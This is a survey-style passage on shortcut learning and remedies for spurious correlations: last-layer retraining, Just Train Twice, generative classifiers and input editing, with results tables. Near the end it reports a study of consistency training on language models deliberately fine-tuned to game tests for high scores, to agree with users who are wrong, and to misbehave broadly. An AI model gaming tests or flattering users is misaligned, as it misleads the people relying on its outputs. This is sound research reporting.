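The early layers of an image network turn a picture into a list of features, and the last layer combines them into an answer. A network that relies on backgrounds may have learned nothing about birds, or it may have learned about birds and given the background too much weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separated these possibilities by testing networks on birds against plain grey:

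| Training images in which the background matched the bird | Worst-group accuracy, usual test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any images of birds on the wrong background recognised birds well when the background was removed. Training only on images with grey backgrounds gave 95.5%, which is hardly better.

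This suggests a remedy that takes little computation. The developer trains a network as usual, discards its last layer, and trains a new one on a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group, keeping the rest of the network fixed. On the standard version of Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. The balanced examples should be ones the network hasn't trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues got worse results when they reused training data, and *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) also reports good results from keeping the two sets separate.

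In earlier work on simplicity bias, Shah and colleagues found that networks ignored a picture of a vehicle when a digit above it gave the same answer. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the test with vehicles, clothes or a second digit below the first. When the top digit always matched the label in training, the networks scored 0% on mismatched pairs. With a new last layer, they could still identify the lower picture accurately if it showed clothes or a digit, but not if it showed a vehicle. When 1% of the training pairs were mismatched, they could identify all three. Even with simplicity bias, a network can therefore learn a core feature and barely use it, unless that feature is much harder to learn than the shortcut and the training data contain no exceptions.

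The Waterbirds networks had already trained on ImageNet and may have learned some of what they knew about birds there, but the networks in the digit tests had no such pretraining. Other results show that the last layer isn't always the problem. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, report that networks sometimes discard important features before the last layer, and that using all the layers significantly improves worst-group accuracy. Ravuru and Srivastava found that last-layer retraining lowered BERT's score on MultiNLI by 3.4 points without making it more reliable. They suggest that the last layer can't correct for sentence patterns that affect all three labels.

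A test of texture and shape supports the same conclusion. When the two conflicted, a standard ImageNet network classified images by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining only its last layer on images without their original textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images gave 81.4%.

### When nobody has recorded the groups

Labelling the group of every training example is expensive, and impossible if nobody knows the shortcut. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, used a network's own mistakes to guess which examples belong to the minority:

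1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but only briefly.
2. List the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Train a new network on all the data, with each listed example repeated many times.

The method relies on networks learning the shortcut first, so that their early mistakes are mostly on minority examples. On average across four datasets, it raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. The gain in worst-group accuracy closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO.

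Kirichenko and colleagues compared these methods on the same four datasets. The fourth, CivilComments, contains online comments that a model must label as toxic or not, and the shortcut is any mention of certain groups, such as Muslims. Each cell shows worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets:

| | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
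| Group labels used | None | For tuning | For tuning and the new layer | For all training and tuning |
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 86.7% (93.3%) | 92.9% (94.2%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 46.9% (95.3%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 88.3% (91.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% (82.8%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 74.7% (82.1%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 69.3% (91.1%) | 70.1% (87.2%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

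Every remedy lowered average accuracy, because the shortcut really does help on data from the same source.

Just Train Twice still needs some group labels, to choose how long the first network trains and how often to repeat its mistakes. Fazla and Hashemi dispense with them entirely. They first train a network to exaggerate the shortcut, by giving more weight after each pass to the examples it already finds easy. They then freeze it and train a second network alongside it, so that the second has to learn whatever the first can't explain. Each example's average loss during training, a cheap stand-in for Feldman's memorisation measure, shows how hard it was for each network. The researchers keep a tenth of the data, favouring examples that were hard for the first network and filling any remaining places with examples of varying difficulty for the second. Finally, they train an ordinary network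 on that tenth:

| Dataset | Ordinary training, all data | Ordinary training, selected tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% (98.0%) | 91.9% (92.8%) |
| Coloured digits | 56.6% (76.0%) | 83.4% (91.8%) |
| MetaShift (images) | 73.2% (87.3%) | 79.4% (85.0%) |
| UrbanCars (images) | 66.0% (83.3%) | 84.3% (86.9%) |

Training on a random tenth of Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of only 62.2%, so the benefit came from the choice of examples, not from using fewer. A random tenth balanced with true group labels gave 92.7%, slightly more than the new method. On Waterbirds, the method therefore serves mainly as a substitute for group labels, and its success is further evidence that the mix of examples causes the errors.

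### How good is ordinary training?

Researchers who propose a remedy have more incentive to tune it well than to tune its rivals. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine algorithms for training a model on several sources so that it works on a new one. They tested the algorithms under the same conditions on seven datasets, and ordinary training, carefully implemented, matched the best published results on all seven. They also argue that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings, since a developer can't tune a model on data that nobody has seen yet.

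On Waterbirds, the measured gain from a remedy depends heavily on the baseline. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% for ordinary training with the usual settings. Kirichenko and colleagues reported 74.9%, and Fazla and Hashemi, who gave the two kinds of bird equal weight, reported 81.2%. A remedy that scores 86% would therefore be 26 points better than the lowest baseline but only about 5 points better than the highest. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that taking larger steps during training made networks less dependent on shortcuts across many datasets.

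Later comparisons suggest that special methods help when they have group labels. The remedies in the four-dataset comparison all used them, if only for tuning. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tuned every method on source data without group labels. Just Train Twice then scored 32.9% on the worst group in Waterbirds, against 32.2% for ordinary training, and 42.1% on CelebA, against 50.5%. These networks had no pretraining, which explains some of the low scores. But Liu and colleagues had also found that group labels were essential for tuning their method. With the labels, even simple subsampling reached 89.1% on Waterbirds in Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, so much of the benefit seems to come from knowing the groups rather than from the algorithm.

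Remedies that work on small problems don't always work on larger ones. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reported that making networks learn different features overcame shortcuts in simple settings. In language modelling, however, groups of networks trained this way did no better on unfamiliar text than groups that differed only in their random starting points.

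### Classifiers that model the whole input

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given an input. Li, Kumar and Pathak tested *generative classifiers*, which learn the probability of the input given each label and choose the label that makes the input most likely, after allowing for how common each label is. For text, the model estimates the probability of a comment following a "toxic" marker and following a "not toxic" marker, and the researchers compare the two. For images, they add noise to the picture and test which label best helps the model remove it.

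A classifier of this kind can't reach a low loss by learning the background alone, because it has to account for the bird as well. The table compares the two approaches, with accuracy on source data in brackets:

| Dataset | What changes | Ordinary classifier | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 32.2% (88.8%) | 79.4% (96.8%) |
| CelebA | Worst group | 50.5% (92.4%) | 69.4% (91.2%) |
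| Camelyon (tissue slides) | New hospital | 78.3% (95.2%) | 90.8% (98.3%) |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later period, worst region | 27.5% (51.1%) | 35.8% (62.8%) |
| CivilComments | Worst group | 53.3% (90.6%) | 61.4% (79.8%) |

The experiments also support gradient starvation as a cause. The gradient from majority examples soon shrank almost to nothing in the ordinary text classifier, but not in the generative one. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the two kinds of classifier had the same design and size in one of the text tests, and larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds.

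The method has serious drawbacks. The researchers call the computing needed to classify each input "impractically high", especially for images. On CivilComments, accuracy on source data fell by almost 11 points. On CelebA, ordinary training with equal numbers of each hair colour did nearly as well, at 68.9%. A pretrained network with a new last layer did better than the generative classifier on Waterbirds, though it needs group labels.

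Generative classifiers also might not help the hospital in the scanner example. In a simplified model, they did better when the core feature was very reliable and worse when it was noisy. They give more weight to whichever feature matches the label most consistently, and at the first hospital that is the scanner.

### Averaging over edited inputs

Users without access to a language model's parameters can't retrain it, but they can change its inputs. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) create a version of each input for every possible value of the shortcut, then average the model's predictions across the versions. If the shortcut is gender, the model makes one prediction for a biography written as a man's and another for the same biography written as a woman's.

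In a hypothetical example, 95% of the attorneys in the training data are men and 95% of the paralegals are women, and the job description in a new biography implies an 80% chance that the person is an attorney. A model that fits the training data perfectly would estimate that chance at 98.7% if the biography describes a man and 17.4% if it describes a woman. The average of the two estimates is 58%, well below 80%. But averaging distorts the estimate for every biography in the same way, so the biographies are still ranked correctly by how likely the person is to be an attorney. The researchers proved that a weighted average also preserves this order, as long as the weights are the same for every biography.

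Recovering the 80% requires giving the man's version a weight of 77%, the share of men among training biographies with that job description. In general, nobody can work out the right weights from the model and unlabelled data alone. The same two outputs would arise if men made up half of the attorneys and 0.28% of the paralegals in training, but the true chance would then be about 30%. Matton and colleagues show that the model's probabilities for the edited texts can supply the weights, but only under assumptions that often fail. Their method checks for signs of failure and falls back on the plain average if it finds them.

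They tested six open models on biographies and on grading mathematics, where the shortcut was a user's statement that the solution was right or wrong. In the test data, the link between shortcut and answer was the reverse of the one used for fine-tuning. The scores are AUCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Task | No correction | Edited inputs | Fine-tuned on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
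| Grading, fine-tuned on biased data | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Biographies, fine-tuned on biased data | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Grading, no fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.61 | Not applicable |
| Biographies, no fine-tuning | 0.76 | 0.79 | Not applicable |

In the first two rows, the models learned to predict the whole text as well as the label. When they learned only the label, edited inputs gave 0.68 on grading, well below the 0.79 from balanced data.

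The edits changed little except the shortcut, so the large gains are good evidence that the shortcut caused the errors. But the user has to know the shortcut and all its values, run one prediction per value, and have a reliable way to make the edits. For the biographies, another language model made the edits.

### Finding the shortcut first

Ravuru and Srivastava's search for surface patterns in text can supply the missing knowledge. Their system writes each pattern as a short piece of code, which can then sort the training examples into groups. Retraining BERT's last layer with these groups raised its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues had reached with human labels. Average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. The search found six of the eight identities that human annotators had marked, but missed "male" and "female".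 A simpler search for words linked to toxicity found only insults.

The best remedy depended on the task. For sentence pairs, researchers trained BERT together with a small model that was given only the surface patterns, which left BERT to learn the rest. They also gave more weight to under-represented combinations of pattern and label. This method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, a test in which words shared by the two sentences are misleading, from 52.4% to 65.0%. On CivilComments, the same method did worse than last-layer retraining.

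In film reviews, where the patterns had no measurable effect on the model, removing them left accuracy almost unchanged. This supports checking that a model uses a pattern before trying to correct for it. The search can't find shortcuts that are hard to express as a simple test on the text, such as a writer's general style.

### Correcting contradictory answers

Correcting labels can help a lot when the errors follow a pattern. The hospital software predicted spending instead of illness, and using a better label nearly doubled the share of Black patients it selected. Random errors often do less harm, as Krestnikov's experiments showed.

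Automatic cleaning is likely to miss consistent errors. If the same mistake runs through the whole dataset, the model that confident learning uses to check the labels will learn the mistake, and its predictions will match the wrong labels. Deleting every flagged example is also risky, since reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags, and some of the rest may be rare but correct examples that a network needs to memorise.

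Another approach leaves the labels alone and trains a model to agree with itself, for instance by having it answer a question several ways and then training it on the answer it prefers. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each fine-tuned to have a particular fault. For the five methods that train a model on answers it generates, the results on the smaller models were:

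| Fault | Runs in which the fault became less common |
|---|---|
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning | 72% |
| Exploiting flaws in a test to get a high score | 63% |
| Relying on a planted false correlation | 50% |
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 25% |

The last fault came from incomplete data. The models had trained on arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was always right, so "agree with the user" fitted every example. Consistency training usually made the models agree even more, probably because agreement stays the same however the question is worded. Exploiting a test takes many forms, which makes it easier to disrupt.

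A control suggests that the revision step entrenched the fault. When the researchers trained models on a single answer the models had written themselves, without selection or revision, the rate of false agreement barely changed (−0.7 points). Training on revised answers raised it by 7.8 points. The effect was close to zero in a model that had already had ordinary post-training, so the method doesn't harm every model. It can make answers more consistent, but it provides no independent check on which answers are right.

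### Filling gaps and declining to answer

The most direct remedy for incomplete data is to collect the missing kind of example, which requires the developer to know what is missing. Adding questions about true inventions to the Tülu 3 data reduced wrong denials. Adding reversed text let models recall invented facts in both directions, but rewording the same facts in the original order did not. Last-layer retraining suggests that a small amount of the right data can be enough if the network has already learned the core feature.

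Abstention is useful when a model lacks a fact and shows its uncertainty, as GPT-5 did when it gave two inconsistent answers to the same question. It protects much less against a shortcut, because a model can be confidently wrong. At the first hospital, 90% of patients with portable scans are ill, so a model that has learned the scanner rule is 90% confident about every portable scan. Suppose a wrong diagnosis loses 3 points and a right one earns 1. The model should answer whenever its confidence exceeds 75%, so it never abstains. At the second hospital it is right half the time and loses an average of 1 point per patient, while abstaining would score 0. Matton and colleagues measured similar overconfidence in their biased grading models, where the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 89 percentage points before correction.

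### A three-part check

A developer who suspects a particular shortcut can test for it without retraining anything. For the scanner example, the check would go as follows:

1. *Measure error by group.* Take 1,000 held-out scans from the first hospital and divide them by scanner type and illness. Score each of the four groups separately.
2. *Measure error on data from another source.* Score the model on scans from the second hospital, labelled by the same rules.
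3. *Change only the suspected shortcut.* Edit the marks that reveal the scanner type, leave the lungs alone, and count how many answers change. Repeat with an equally large edit elsewhere in the image as a control.

The two rules would give these results:

| Measurement | "Portable means ill" | Reads the lungs |
|---|---|---|
| Error, 450 ill patients with portable scans | 0% | 15% |
| Error, 450 healthy patients with fixed scans | 0% | 15% |
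| Error, 50 ill patients with fixed scans | 100% | 15% |
| Error, 50 healthy patients with portable scans | 100% | 15% |
| Error, second hospital | 50% | 15% |
| Answers changed by editing the scanner marks | 100% | 0% |

With only 50 scans in a group, a true error rate of 15% could easily be measured as anything from 5% to 25%. If the second hospital shares the first one's practices, the shortcut will still work there and the error rate will look low. An edit may also change something besides the shortcut, so the control is necessary.

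The results are more informative together than separately. If error is high in the minority groups and at the second hospital, and the edit changes far more answers than the control does, the shortcut is very probably the cause. If error is high only at the second hospital and the edit changes few answers, the developer should look for another cause, such as patients who are harder to diagnose or a different standard for recording the disease.
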